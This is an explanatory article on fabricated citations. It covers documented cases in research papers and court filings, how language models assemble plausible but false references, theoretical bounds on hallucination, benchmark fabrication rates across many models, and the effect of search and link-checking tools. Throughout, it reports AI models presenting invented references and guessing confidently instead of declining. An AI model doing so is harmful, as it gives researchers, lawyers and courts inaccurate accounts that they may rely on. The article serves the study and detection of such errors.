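# Fabricated citations and technical details that look right to experts

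## What a fabricated reference is and why readers normally trust references

A citation, or reference, is a short description of a published work that lets a reader find it. Researchers use citations to show where a claim comes from, and lawyers use them to point to earlier court decisions that support their side. A fabricated reference is a citation to a work or court decision that does not exist as described. People made such references, mostly by accident, long before computers could write, but language models (programs that write by repeatedly predicting a likely next piece of text) now produce them easily. Researchers use the word "hallucination" for false content that a language model presents as fact.

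Many fabricated references have the form and vocabulary that a specialist expects, and many have got past lawyers, judges and peer reviewers (the researchers who assess a paper before a journal or conference accepts it). Some of these people may have missed the fabrications because they never looked at the references, rather than because the references convinced them.

### The parts of a citation

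A citation in a research paper lets a reader trace a claim to its evidence (İlter, 2026, *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?*). A typical entry gives the authors, title, venue (the journal or conference), year and pages. Many entries also include an identifier, most commonly a DOI, a permanent code whose first half belongs to the organisation that registered it. Papers on arXiv, a free server where researchers post their work, have an arXiv number instead. Much of this information is redundant, so a wrong page number does little harm when the title is right. The redundancy also helps anyone checking an entry, because all the parts have to agree.

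American court citations put the same sort of information into a code. Take "995 F.2d 348, 352–53 (2d Cir. 1993)", which would follow the name of a case. The opinion begins on page 348 of volume 995 of the Federal Reporter, second series, a law report, and the cited passage is on pages 352 to 353. The federal appeals court for the Second Circuit decided the case in 1993. Lawyers call the exact page a pincite, and in 2024 a federal court in Ohio warned an attorney that it would disregard case citations without one. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) describes that warning and explains that inventing a case is so serious because attorneys argue from past decisions, so a lawyer who invents a decision has in effect invented law. A New York federal court called this "an abuse of the adversary system" in *Mata v. Avianca* (2023).

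### Two fabrications, field by field

*Beyond Monolingual Assumptions* (2025) is a survey of language technology for code-switching, which means mixing languages within a conversation or a sentence. One of its more than 300 references is to a paper with the short name ContrastiveMix. A paper of that name does exist. Do, Lee and Hwang (2024) presented *ContrastiveMix* at NAACL, a large computational linguistics conference.

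| Field | Entry in the survey | Real paper |
|---|---|---|
| Short name | ContrastiveMix | ContrastiveMix |
| Rest of the title | Overcoming code-mixing dilemmas in multilingual spoken language understanding | Overcoming Code-Mixing Dilemma in Cross-Lingual Transfer for Information Retrieval |
| Authors | Wan-Ting Lin, Peng-Jen Chen, Yang Liu | Junggeun Do, Jaeseong Lee, Seung-won Hwang |
| Conference | NAACL 2024, Mexico City | NAACL 2024, Mexico City |
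| Volume | Volume 1, Long Papers | Volume 2, Short Papers |
| Pages | 5984–6000 | 197–204 |

The name, conference, city and year are right, but the authors, volume, pages and subject are wrong. Do and colleagues studied text search across languages, not speech. They found that training on mixed-language data helps a model align languages but makes it worse at matching a query to the right passage. The false details still fit one another. Seventeen pages is a believable length for a long paper, although the real one is a short paper of eight pages. The one clue for a specialist was that Lee and Hwang appear together on two other code-mixing papers in the same list. To use it, the specialist would have to remember who wrote ContrastiveMix or look it up.

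İlter found this entry while auditing fifty survey papers and calls it a chimeric reference. Each part is plausible and some parts come from real publications, but together they describe a publication that does not exist. İlter says the entry could have come from a language model, an author working from memory, or reference software filled from a faulty source. Two invented co-authors appear in separate entries in this survey, which makes independent human errors less likely but does not settle the cause.

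The legal example comes from Liu and colleagues, who had eight successive ChatGPT models draft legal documents and then checked the citations. It reads "In re Grand Jury Subpoenas, 995 F.2d 348, 352–53 (2d Cir. 1993)". The name suggests a dispute over orders to give evidence to a grand jury, but page 348 of that volume is in *Malcolm v. National Gypsum Co.*, an asbestos case. A New York court, deciding whether to try several asbestos claims together, cites *Malcolm* as beginning on page 346 and gives the same appeals court and year. The fabricated citation therefore has the right court and year for the page, but the wrong case. Anyone who opened the volume would see the error at once, but they couldn't detect it from the form of the citation.

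### Kinds of fabrication

It helps to ask separately whether a cited work exists, whether the printed details match it, and whether it supports the claim.

A wholly invented reference cites a work that does not exist. Ansari (2026), in *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review*, classified 100 fabricated citations from papers that NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, accepted in 2025. One was for "EST: Event spatio-temporal transformer for object recognition with event cameras", and it listed four authors and a page range in the 2023 proceedings of a signal-processing conference. The proceedings contain no such paper. In a Nevada court, a litigant without a lawyer cited a nonexistent case, "Graham v. Nyquist (1974)". A cruder version is a template that was never filled in. One accepted NeurIPS paper credited a driving benchmark to "Firstname Lastname and Others" and noted that the web address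 was still to come.

Other fabrications lead to a real work whose details do not match. Chimeric references often do this, and so do references with a borrowed identifier, meaning a real DOI, arXiv number or law-report citation that belongs to another work. Ansari found an entry on "few-shot learning" whose arXiv number leads to a real paper with a different title and different authors. A reader who clicks the link and sees a paper may not check further. The grand jury citation works the same way, and practising lawyers have filed similar ones. In a Pennsylvania case, an attorney gave *Tinch v. Video Industrial Services* a database number that belongs to *Dolberry v. Jakob*. İlter found a chimeric entry that is harder to catch. It lists invented authors and adds "with GPT-4" to the title, but it carries the correct arXiv number for the paper it distorts, so following the number seems to confirm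 the entry.

A reference can have every detail right and still mislead. A misrepresented source is a real work that a writer cites for something it does not say. In another Pennsylvania case, a lawyer cited *Blackwell v. Eskin*, a real decision, for a rule about proving the exact words of a defamatory statement, but the decision contains no such rule. An altered quotation attributes words to a real source that does not contain them. A litigant in Colorado quoted the Supreme Court in *Chambers v. NASCO* on courts' "inherent power to police themselves", but Liu and colleagues report that the quotation does not appear in the decision. They also count wrong pincites, where the case is right but the cited page does not contain the point.

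These kinds are not sharply separated. Ansari defines a total fabrication as an entry that shares nothing with any real work, including identifiers, yet reports that such entries often carry a working identifier from another paper. İlter counts an entry with two added co-authors, an altered title and a new venue as a fabrication, but puts an entry with an altered title and a changed first name in a separate category for real works with damaged details. Someone else could reasonably draw that line elsewhere, so two audits of the same reference list could produce different counts.

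### False references before AI

Invented court citations existed before language models, though Liu and colleagues describe them as rare. The best-documented case in research is "The art of writing a scientific article", attributed to Van der Geer, Hanraads and Lupton (2000), which nobody wrote. The publisher Elsevier made up the entry to show authors how to format a reference. In *The mystery of the phantom reference*, Harzing and Kroonenberg (2017) found 398 publications in Web of Science, a large citation index, that cited it.

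Kroonenberg, a retired statistician, saw the entry in a journal's instructions for authors and at first believed it because he had a former colleague called Van de Geer. Then he noticed that the entry spelled the name "Van der Geer", with an extra "r". He searched for the journal and found one with nearly the same name that had begun only in 2002. The entry also gave the volume as 163, a high number for a field in which journals normally publish one volume a year.

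Hundreds of authors cited the phantom reference, and very little of this required anyone to find it convincing. Nearly 90% of the citing papers were in conference proceedings, mostly from Elsevier's Procedia series, and at least one conference template ended with the phantom entry as a sample. Harzing and Kroonenberg conclude that authors forgot to delete it. This was rare, affecting under 0.5% of some 85,000 Procedia papers. It also doesn't explain why, in eight of the twelve papers they opened from the twenty most-cited, the phantom supported a statement on a quite different subject. Harzing suspects a typesetting bug, made harder to notice by numbered references, which hide the title from anyone reading the sentence. When Retraction Watch, a news site on scientific errors, asked several of the citing authors for its report *The "phantom reference"* (2017), all of them blamed some kind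 of mistake. The citations continued after the publicity, and Harzing (2019), in *The phantom reference strikes again*, counted more than 500.

Two electrical engineers had already tried to measure how often people cite without reading. Simkin and Roychowdhury (2002), in *Read before you cite!*, looked at 4,300 citations to a famous physics paper. Of these, 196 contained a misprint, but there were only 45 different misprints, and one of them appeared 78 times. Someone who repeats another person's misprint has almost certainly copied the reference. If T is the number of misprinted citations and D the number of distinct misprints, then T − D people copied. Giving the other D the benefit of the doubt, the share of citers who went to the source is

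R ≈ D/T = 45/196 ≈ 0.23.

A fuller model assumes that people who copy a citation can also introduce new misprints. If N is the total number of citations, this model gives R = (D/T) × (N − T)/(N − D), or about 0.22. Dropping one simplifying assumption lowers the estimate to 0.17. The headline figure that only about 20% of citers read the original comes from these estimates.

Simkin and Roychowdhury put the chance of two people making the same one-digit slip in a four-digit page number at one in 10,000, which is too low. Changing one digit of such a number gives only about 36 alternatives, so some repeats will be coincidence, though chance comes nowhere near explaining 78 identical errors out of 196. *Sloppy Science*, a blog post from Princeton's technology policy centre (CITP), raises a larger doubt: a scientist can read a paper and then copy the reference from somewhere else. Simkin and Roychowdhury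 reply that someone holding the original had little reason to copy, and they count as a "reader" anyone who consulted the original or a trusted database when preparing the list. Another physicist who studies citations put the 20% figure nearer 50%, according to the US Office of Research Integrity (ORI, 2003). It seems safest to treat the 20% as an estimate about copying. Copying matters more for fabricated references anyway, because whoever passed on a misprint did not compare the entry with the work.

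The habit has continued. Mindwise's *Citing is Easy, Reading is Hard*, a post on a Groningen psychology blog, describes an incorrect citation that 21 later papers reproduced exactly. In *GHOSTCITE*, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) found the same wrong title for a well-known machine learning paper in 16 conference papers, and traced the error to a likely source, the "cite" button on a reviewing website.

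### Why readers trusted references, and two explanations of a miss

Before language models, trusting references by default was sensible because a convincing fake took work. The forger had to know who wrote on the topic, where they published, and what volume and page numbers in that journal looked like. Anyone who knew all this could usually find a real paper with less effort and no risk to their career. So a detailed, well-formed reference was decent evidence that somebody had copied it from a record, even if not from the work itself.

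Checking references, by comparison, took a lot of time. Suppose one reference in a thousand is false, and it takes five minutes to search for a cited work in an independent record and compare its details with the citation. Finding one false reference would take about 83 hours. Xu and colleagues argue that verifying the 30 to 50 references in a typical paper is more than reviewers can manage, and their own team of sixteen needed about a month to go through 2,530 suspicious ones. Language models supply names, venues and page numbers with almost no effort from the writer, so these details no longer show that anyone consulted the work, while checking them by hand still takes as long as before.

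When a fabricated reference gets past an expert, the expert may never have examined it, in which case its appearance played no part, or may have examined it and wrongly judged it genuine. These two failures need different remedies, because teaching reviewers to spot suspicious entries doesn't help with entries they skip, and making them look at every entry may achieve little if the fakes are good enough.

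It is hard to explain how "Firstname Lastname" got through unless no one read it attentively. The ContrastiveMix entry could have deceived a careful reader, but there is no record that a careful reader ever considered it. Ansari attributes the NeurIPS misses largely to the plausibility of the fakes, but this is a guess about the reviewers, because the data consist only of the citations they missed. The survey by Xu and colleagues instead suggests that reviewers don't look closely, since 76.7% of the 30 who answered said they do not check references thoroughly. That is self-report from a small group, and reviewers who don't check thoroughly may still glance down the list and be deceived by a convincing fake. Separating the two explanations takes evidence of what readers actually did, such as a lawyer's sworn account or an experiment in which people have to mark each reference as real or false.

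## How language models invent references, and how often

A language model that writes without a search tool has no catalogue to consult. It consists of numbers that training has adjusted until the model predicts text well, and it produces a reference in the same way as any other text. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). The software picks one of the likelier tokens, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, treat a model as a probability distribution over whole passages, which is the same thing as the product of these steps:

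P(t₁, …, tₘ) = P(t₁) × P(t₂ | t₁) × … × P(tₘ | t₁, …, tₘ₋₁)

Each factor is the probability of one token given all the tokens before it. None of the steps checks whether the cited work exists.

### One reference, token by token

Xu and colleagues found a NeurIPS 2025 paper that cites "Adaptive watermarking for source code protection", listed as a 2023 article by Alex Brown and James Wilson in the *Journal of Software Engineering*. They could not find the article in any major database and think the entry shows clear signs of a language model. Nobody recorded how the entry was produced, so the following is a reconstruction of how a model could have produced it.

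Suppose the model has just written a paragraph about hiding ownership marks in program code and has begun a reference list. Reference lists follow strict patterns that occur throughout the training text, so almost all the probability for the next token goes to names. If the training text strongly linked this topic to one famous paper, the name of that paper's first author would get most of the probability, and the rest of the real reference would probably follow. But no single paper dominates this topic, so the probability spreads thinly over many names, including common ones such as Brown and Wilson.

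The model generates the title next. The paragraph already contains "watermarking" and "source code", the marks are meant for protection, and engineering titles often start with "adaptive". A title about source code makes a software journal likely, and "Journal of Software Engineering" uses the most common words for the name of one. The topic makes a recent year likely, so the model ends the entry with 2023. Because each token depends on the ones before it, the false details are consistent with one another, as they were in the ContrastiveMix entry.

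Experiments support the main parts of this account. Models follow the requested format almost perfectly, whether or not the content is accurate. Zhao, Tang and Qian (2026), in *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?*, asked four models for evidence on 144 research questions. When they told the models to cite only works from a given range of years, at most 2.6% of any model's citations fell outside it. But the share of Claude Sonnet's citations that their software could match to a real work dropped from 38.1% to 11.9%. Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, had nine models whose weights are public write 108,000 references in eight citation styles. The style made no measurable difference to the errors.

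The same procedure gives a correct reference when the model has learned the whole sequence well enough from its training text. When Xu and colleagues ran their prompts repeatedly, the titles that recurred were famous ones, such as "U-Net" in computer vision. Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, ran prompts three times on each of ten models. Of the citations that a model gave at least twice, 88.9% matched a real work, compared with 28.6% of those it gave only once. An invented reference tends to change from run to run because many continuations are about equally likely.

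Models also seem to invent new references rather than copy fake ones from their training text. In *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) removed one reference from each of 69 passages in published papers and asked 26 models to supply it. In 50 of the passages, the removed reference was a known fabrication. The models' answers for those passages hardly resembled the fabricated references, with an average title similarity of 0.34 on a scale from 0 to 1.

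Many references are partly recalled and partly invented. When the models in this test named a real paper with a working identifier, they got the journal right 97.1% of the time and the year 95.8%, but the author list only 51.7%. Typically they got the first author right and invented the co-authors, probably because writers usually mention a paper by its first author and "et al.", so that name appears far more often in the training text than the others.

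Identifiers are hard for language models to get right because a paper's topic gives no clue to its number in PubMed, the main index of medical research. *High Rates of Fabricated and Inaccurate References in ChatGPT-Generated Medical Content* (Bhattacharyya, Miller and colleagues, 2023) found that GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, got this number wrong in 93% of references. One reference had the right authors, title and journal but the wrong year, volume, pages and PubMed number. Topaz and colleagues saw a model give the exact title of a study on fat tissue and heart disease with the PubMed number of an orthodontics paper. A reference can therefore end up with another paper's identifier without anyone intending to deceive.

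Chen and colleagues also found that authors were the least accurate field. In lists of fifteen references, none of their nine models got the authors right more than 14% of the time, while the best got the title right about 40% of the time. The first two references in a list were the most accurate. The best model's DOIs were right more often than its titles, which is odd. Chen and colleagues suggest that it had memorised many identifiers. But their software looked up the DOI first, so a real DOI from a different paper may have counted as correct and caused a real title to be marked wrong.

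The activity inside a model differs between right and wrong details, but readers see only the text, which looks equally confident either way. Chen and colleagues recorded this activity in one model, Qwen2.5-32B, as it processed finished references, and trained simple classifiers to separate correct fields from wrong ones. The classifiers scored between 0.81 and 0.92, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A classifier trained on one field was close to chance on the others, so this model seems to have no general signal for an invented reference. When the researchers suppressed the small groups of units most closely linked to the errors, accuracy improved.

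### Facts that appear only once in training

Kalai and Vempala prove that a calibrated language model will produce falsehoods even if its training text contains none. A model is calibrated if its probabilities match the frequencies in real text, just as a weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days they give a 30% chance of rain. Training a model to predict text pushes it towards calibration. The proof concerns arbitrary facts, which can't be predicted from a rule, such as what a particular person had for lunch last Tuesday.

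Any future text will contain some facts that were not in the training text. A method that goes back to Alan Turing estimates their share. If a fifth of a large sample consists of facts that appear exactly once, then about a fifth of the next batch will be facts that were not in the sample. A calibrated model therefore has to give about a fifth of its probability to statements it has not seen. Nothing in its training distinguishes the true unseen statements from the false ones, and the false ones are far more numerous, so nearly all of that fifth goes to falsehoods.

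The bound in the 2023 paper holds with a probability of at least 99%:

hallucination rate ≥ (facts seen once)/n − miscalibration − 300F/H − 7/√n

Here n is the number of training documents, F is the number of facts of this kind, and H is the number of similar false statements. The proof assumes that the documents are independent and free of errors, and that each has at most one such fact. It also assumes that unseen statements are on average equally likely to be true and that none is far more probable than the rest. *Innovation* (2026) points out that without this last assumption, the bound gives no information once the training text is large enough relative to the number of unseen statements.

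The original model wrote without a prompt and could not decline to answer. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extend the result to questions that have one correct answer, chosen at random, where "I don't know" is also allowed. With a probability of at least 99%,

error rate ≥ s − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

N is the number of training examples, and s is the share of them whose question appears with an answer only once. The variable m is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question, and δ measures how far the model is from calibration. The questions put to the model must come from the same distribution as the training questions.

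Suppose there are 100 million training examples, and 20 million of them are the only mention of somebody's birthday, so s = 0.20. Each person has 364 possible wrong dates, so 2/m is about 0.005. The next term is (35 + 6 × 18.4)/10,000, or about 0.015. If the model is perfectly calibrated, δ is zero, and the error rate is at least 0.20 − 0.005 − 0.015 = 0.18. Kalai and colleagues also prove that a calibrated model can keep its error rate to about 20.1% in this case, so the share of facts seen once is a good guide to the lowest rate such a model can achieve. With only a million examples and the same s, the guaranteed minimum falls to about 8%.

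Kalai and Vempala say that this mostly does not apply to references. Authors want people to find their papers, so a published work usually appears in several places, including CVs, university pages and indexes. Only very recent papers are likely to appear just once. Kalai and Vempala conclude that there is no statistical reason a model must invent references. They suggest limited capacity as another cause, since a model has to store a great deal besides bibliographies, and they recommend consulting a database.

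The 2025 paper makes a broader argument that also covers references. A model's own probabilities can be used to sort valid statements from errors. Kalai and colleagues show that a calibrated model's rate of generating errors is at least about twice its rate of sorting statements wrongly, provided that errors greatly outnumber valid answers. Anything that makes real and false references hard to tell apart will therefore lead to false ones, whether the cause is rarity, a model that is too small or mistakes in the training text. This argument explains less than the birthday result because it doesn't predict how often a model will get references wrong.

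### Why models guess instead of declining

The bounds apply to base models, which have only learned to predict text, and neither paper concludes that models must always invent things. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program could answer a fixed list of questions from a database, use a calculator for sums, and reply "I don't know" to everything else. This program would never hallucinate, but it would not be calibrated. Developers train base models further before releasing them, which can teach them to decline to answer, and released models can also search.

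Kalai and colleagues blame grading for the guesses that remain. On a test that awards one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else, a guess with a 30% chance of being right earns 0.3 points on average, while declining earns nothing. They examined ten popular tests of language models and found that nine use this all-or-nothing scoring. They propose that the instructions should state a confidence threshold, t, and that a wrong answer should cost t/(1 − t) points. An answer with a probability p of being right then earns

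p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

points on average, which is above zero only when p is greater than t. With t = 0.75 a wrong answer costs three points, so the 30% guess loses 1.8 points on average. It's a persuasive account of the incentives, but it rests on reasoning about scores and not on an experiment that trained models under both rules.

*Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) gives better evidence that models tend to answer rather than abstain. Demir used 5,314 passages from American court opinions and asked models to pick the holding (the ruling on a point of law) for which each opinion cited a case. For 1,670 passages, Demir replaced the right holding with one from another case, so the correct choice was "none". Six text-generating models, including several from the second half of 2026, still picked a holding in 38% to 86% of these passages. When the right holding was present, they wrongly chose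 "none" less than 8% of the time. Most of the models were small, cheap ones on low reasoning settings, and picking from a list is easier than writing a citation from memory, so the percentages don't apply to drafting.

Some models decline to give a reference. In the biomedical test by Topaz and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.8 did so in 52.1% of its responses, typically because it could not give reliable details. This gave it the lowest fabrication rate of the 26 models, at 10.2% of all responses, but among the responses that did contain a reference, 21.3% were fabrications. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rarely declined and fabricated 13.0%.

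### Fabrication rates in tests

The early figures are now mainly of historical interest. In April 2023 Bhattacharyya and colleagues had GPT-3.5 write 30 short medical papers. Of the 115 references, 47% did not exist, 46% were real works with wrong details, and 7% were entirely correct.

Xu and colleagues ran a much larger test on models from late 2024 and 2025. They asked 13 models for references in 40 fields of computer science, in batches of 10, 20 or 30. They requested 375,440 citations and extracted 331,809 from the output. Of these, 50.3% had titles that matched no real work. DeepSeek-V3.1 had the lowest rate, at 14.2%, and Hunyuan-A13B, a smaller model from Tencent, had the highest, at 94.9%. Among better-known models, the rate was 21.8% for Claude Sonnet 4, 50.9% for GPT-5 and 59.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers checked 400 of the unmatched citations by hand and agreed with the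 software on 392.

Naser tested ten models, mostly small or mid-range, and found fabrication rates from 11.4% for GPT-5-mini to 56.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5. Newer models did not always fabricate less. Among OpenAI's small models, the rate fell from 45.3% for GPT-4o-mini to 11.4% for GPT-5-mini, while among Anthropic's it rose from 48.8% for Haiku 3.5 to 56.8% for Haiku 4.5.

In the test by Topaz and colleagues, 55.4% of 24,518 responses named a work that was not in any of four indexes. For the five models released in 2026, the figure was 35.3%, and 31.8% of their responses gave a reference that was correct in every field. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, with 54.6% of its references entirely correct. Small models did badly, and Ministral 3B fabricated references 98.4% of the time. The results changed little after adjusting for the fact that most of the passages had originally carried a fake reference,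 which might have made them unusually difficult.

False legal citations have followed a different pattern, becoming rarer and then more common again. Liu and colleagues gave 92 drafting prompts to eight versions of ChatGPT released between late 2023 and late 2025, each the free default at the time, and checked more than 8,000 citations. About 25% of GPT-3.5's citations were false. The rate fell to 1.23% for the best version of GPT-4o, from mid-2024, but was 6.57% for GPT-5.1, a difference too large to put down to chance. The newer models also cited more cases per document and chose less famous ones. The median case cited by GPT-3.5 had itself been cited more than 500 times, compared with 105 times for one version of GPT-4o. Part of the rise may therefore come from attempting harder citations.

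The newest models in the biomedical test came out in May 2026, and later ones may do better. *NitiBench+* (Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot, 2026) tested whether 33 models could decide real Thai court cases and cite the relevant sections of the law. Without a search tool, only five of the open models recalled any Thai law. With a search tool, the best model scored 7.78 out of 10 on the marking scheme that Thai bar examiners use, and the best open model scored 6.39.

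These scores measure how well the models answered the legal question, so they don't show how often the models invented a section. A rate of invented sections would also be hard to compare with a rate of invented papers. Sections of a law are numbered consecutively, so even a poor guess will often match a real section, whereas a guess at a paper's title, author names and venue will almost never match a real work.

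### Why the rates differ so much

GPT-4o's citation accuracy depended heavily on how it was tested. In the legal test, its best version got 98.77% of citations right. When Zhao and colleagues gave it their basic prompt, their software could confirm only 23.5% of its academic citations. In the biomedical test, 47.1% of its responses named a real paper with a working identifier. The tests may have used different releases of GPT-4o, but that could hardly explain such a large gap.

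How often a model invents references depends partly on the request. A model drafting a legal document can choose cases that courts cite often, while Topaz and colleagues demanded a reference for a particular passage. Naser told the models to cite only papers they were confident existed. GPT-5-mini gave 3,555 citations, compared with between 6,800 and 9,000 from the models outside the GPT-5 family. Its fabrication rate of 11.4% is less than a quarter of what Xu and colleagues found for the full GPT-5, which had to give a fixed number of citations. The same prompt can also affect models differently. When Zhao and colleagues asked for a survey of related work, the share of confirmed citations rose from 38.1% to 47.5% for Claude Sonnet but fell from 9.0% to 2.0% for the much smaller Qwen 2.5-14B.

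In the part of Naser's test where prompts did not request citations, the instructions told the ten models not to cite papers, authors or references. The models followed the instruction and produced no formal citations in 3,030 responses. Naser infers that asking for references causes the fabrication, but this result can't show what the models would have done without the instruction.

The rate also varies by field. Naser found 26.6% in language processing and AI, 39.4% in biomedicine, 41.8% in climate and environmental science, and 50.1% in structural engineering. Xu and colleagues found a wider range within computer science, from 28.8% for computational linguistics to 80.2% for digital libraries. Naser's explanation is that AI researchers put most of their papers online for free, while structural engineers publish largely in subscription journals, which appear less in training text. This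 fits the account of how models complete references, but neither study could test it without access to the training text.

Models invent references most often when asked for recent or obscure works. In the test by Xu and colleagues, the share of false references rose from 27.6% for those dated 2000 to 98.8% for those dated 2025. Many real papers from 2025 appeared after the models' training had ended, so the models had little to recall. All ten models Naser tested also invented references more often when asked for recent work than for foundational work. Naser reports rates of 74.1% for recent work and 55.0% for foundational work, which are hard to reconcile with an overall rate of about 42%. Some prompts had the models choose from a supplied list of papers, which may have lowered the overall rate. The finding that models do worse on recent work is more reliable than the size of the gap.

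Studies also define fabrication differently. Suppose a model gives the right title and first author but invents three co-authors. Xu and colleagues compared only titles, so they would count the reference as valid. Topaz and colleagues would count it as a real paper with an error, provided that the identifier worked. Liu and colleagues counted a legal citation as false if the case name and the law-report reference did not match, but did not check whether the case supported the argument. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) lists several more definitions and warns that they make studies hard to compare.

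Naser's data show how much this can change the result. The software gave each citation a score from 0 to 100 for its similarity to a real record, and the main results count everything below 80 as a hallucination. Lowering the line to 65 gives very different rates:

| Model | Hallucinations with the line at 80 | With the line at 65 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 11.4% | 9.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 28.9% | 14.0% |
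| Llama 4 Maverick | 33.5% | 11.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 45.3% | 16.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 47.2% | 23.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.8% | 22.8% |

Across all ten models, the rate falls from about 42% to 17%. Naser had another model search the web for 75 of the citations that scored between 65 and 79, and it found that 71 were real works. So more than half of the "hallucinations" in the main results are probably real papers cited with incorrect details. These citations still need correcting, but a reader who looks one up will probably find the paper.

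Software can also miss real works. Zhao and colleagues classed 36% to 61% of citations as "unresolved", depending on the model and prompt. When they checked 35 of these by hand, 16 were fabrications, 4 were real and the rest stayed uncertain. *Citing Less Critically* (2026) had six models fill gaps in 63,944 passages from real papers, and between 39.5% and 81.9% of the citations matched a record. In samples of the unmatched titles, 97% of Claude 3.5 Haiku's were invented or wrong, compared with 79% of GPT-5.1's. Treating every failed match as a fabrication would therefore overstate fabrication more for the better model, GPT-5.1.

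### What search tools change

A model that picks references from a list it is given almost never invents one. *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?* (2026) gave eleven models lists of papers and asked them to cite about ten from each. At most 1.2% of any model's citations were to something not on the list, and five models made no such errors. The rate for Claude Opus 4.8 was 0.09%, whereas 21.3% of its references were false when it worked from memory in the biomedical test.

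A search tool is supposed to fetch real pages for a model to cite. But the model still writes the reference token by token, and it can write one that the search did not return. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) traced the links in chatbot answers and found that 92.7% of those from GPT-4o came from its search results. The rest, about one link in fourteen, may still work, since a model can remember a real web address.

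In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) tested the links given by eight models with search and two "deep research" agents, which run many searches and write a long report. Depending on the system, 5% to 18% of the links didn't work. To separate invented addresses from pages that had since disappeared, the researchers looked up the failed links in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages, and counted a link as invented if the archive had no copy. By this measure, 3% to 13% of all links were invented, though some may have been real pages that the archive missed.

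The research agents invented 10.7% of their links, compared with 4.8% for the models with ordinary search. The agents' rate was high mostly because of Google's agent, built on Gemini 2.5 Pro, which supplied nearly three-quarters of their links and invented 13.3% of those. OpenAI's agent invented 3.5%, which is below the average for ordinary search. Most of its failed links led to pages that had once existed, which suggests that the agent had retrieved them or found them in an old index. For four other OpenAI models, the archive had no copy of any failed link.

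Chatbots vary just as much. In *Trust, truth and transparency* (2026), Sidhu, Selvamogan and Boddy asked nine chatbots six common questions about surgery in August 2025, with and without a request for references, and checked all 1,249 references they received. Five chatbots invented no references: ChatGPT-5 Think, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok 4 and two versions of Perplexity, a search-based chatbot. Grok 3 invented 34% of its references and DeepSeek's DeepThink mode 25%, though each gave fewer than 30. Some of the false references had invented web addresses at respected institutions such as the Mayo Clinic.

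The four chatbots that invented references were also the four that gave none unless asked. They may have written references from memory when asked, while the others cited pages they had already found. This is a guess, because Sidhu and colleagues did not compare the chatbots with search switched on and off. Sources for their questions were easy to find, because many health services and hospitals publish pages on appendicitis and gallbladder surgery.

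Xu and colleagues ran their prompts with and without search, combined with an instruction to reason step by step, and found no consistent effect on fabrication. A model with a search tool may not use it, or may ignore what it finds, which could explain why their result differs so much from the surgical one. Akarajaradwong and colleagues similarly found that, in Thai law, giving models access to the law as it stood on the date of the case helped only those that searched. Of their 33 models, 27 scored higher with the search tool and six scored lower.

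Models can also check links before they answer. Rao and colleagues gave three models a tool that tests web addresses and let them revise their references. The share of broken links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. These figures exclude links that the tool could not classify, often because a site blocked it. The much smaller GPT-5-nano called the same tool but kept giving addresses that the tool had already rejected, in one case through 14 rounds of correction.

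A working link shows only that a page exists. The page may not support the sentence that cites it, and none of these link tests checked whether it did. Demir describes an earlier evaluation of commercial legal research tools that retrieve documents before answering. The tools hallucinated on 17% to 33% of queries, although their makers had advertised some of them as free of hallucinations.

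## Why a familiar look can mislead people who know the field

Language models build invented references from details that are common for a topic, and a specialist who has spent years reading the same literature expects much the same details. Specialists may therefore be bad at judging whether a reference is genuine by how it looks and sounds, without consulting a record. This could explain only the mistakes they make about references they have examined.

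### The argument from typicality

The argument has five steps:

1. Experts learn what references in their field look like by reading its literature. They come to know who works on a topic, which journals publish on it and how authors usually word their titles.
2. Language models learn from much of the same literature, and when they invent a reference, they combine details that are common for its topic.
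3. So most invented references look typical to an expert.
4. Most real references look typical too, because the expert's idea of what is typical came from them.
5. A person who judges by eye compares a reference with that idea and not with a record.

If all of this holds, a typical look is very weak evidence that a reference is real, and knowing the field helps less than an expert might think. This doesn't mean that experts do worse than novices, because almost any well-formed reference looks right to someone who doesn't know what is typical.

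The claim about models is the easiest to doubt, because models are trained on much more than the specialist literature, and details that are likely for a model may not be typical for an expert. The invented article on watermarking source code listed Alex Brown and James Wilson as authors. Those names are common in English text, but a researcher in software watermarking might wonder why they had never come across either person. Audits of large collections have also found statistical differences between invented and real references, though a reader would struggle to see them in a single list.

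### What a right-looking reference is worth

Illustrative numbers show how weak the evidence could be. Let b be the base rate, meaning the share of references that are fabricated before anyone checks. Let f be the share of invented references that look right to an expert, and r the share of real ones that do. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a right-looking reference is invented is

P(invented | looks right) = b × f / (b × f + (1 − b) × r)

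Suppose 2% of references are invented, and 90% of invented references and 98% of real ones look right. If a reference looks right, the chance that it was invented is 0.018/(0.018 + 0.9604), or about 1.8%, barely lower than the 2% the expert started with.

The same formula works for a lookup, where the reader searches for the cited work in an independent record and compares its details with the citation. Suppose a lookup finds 97% of real references and mistakenly "finds" 2% of invented ones. Out of 10,000 references, the two methods would give these results:

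| Result | Real references | Invented references | Share invented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks right | 9,604 | 180 | 1.8% |
| Looks wrong | 196 | 20 | 9.3% |
| Lookup finds it | 9,506 | 4 | 0.04% |
| Lookup fails | 294 | 196 | 40% |

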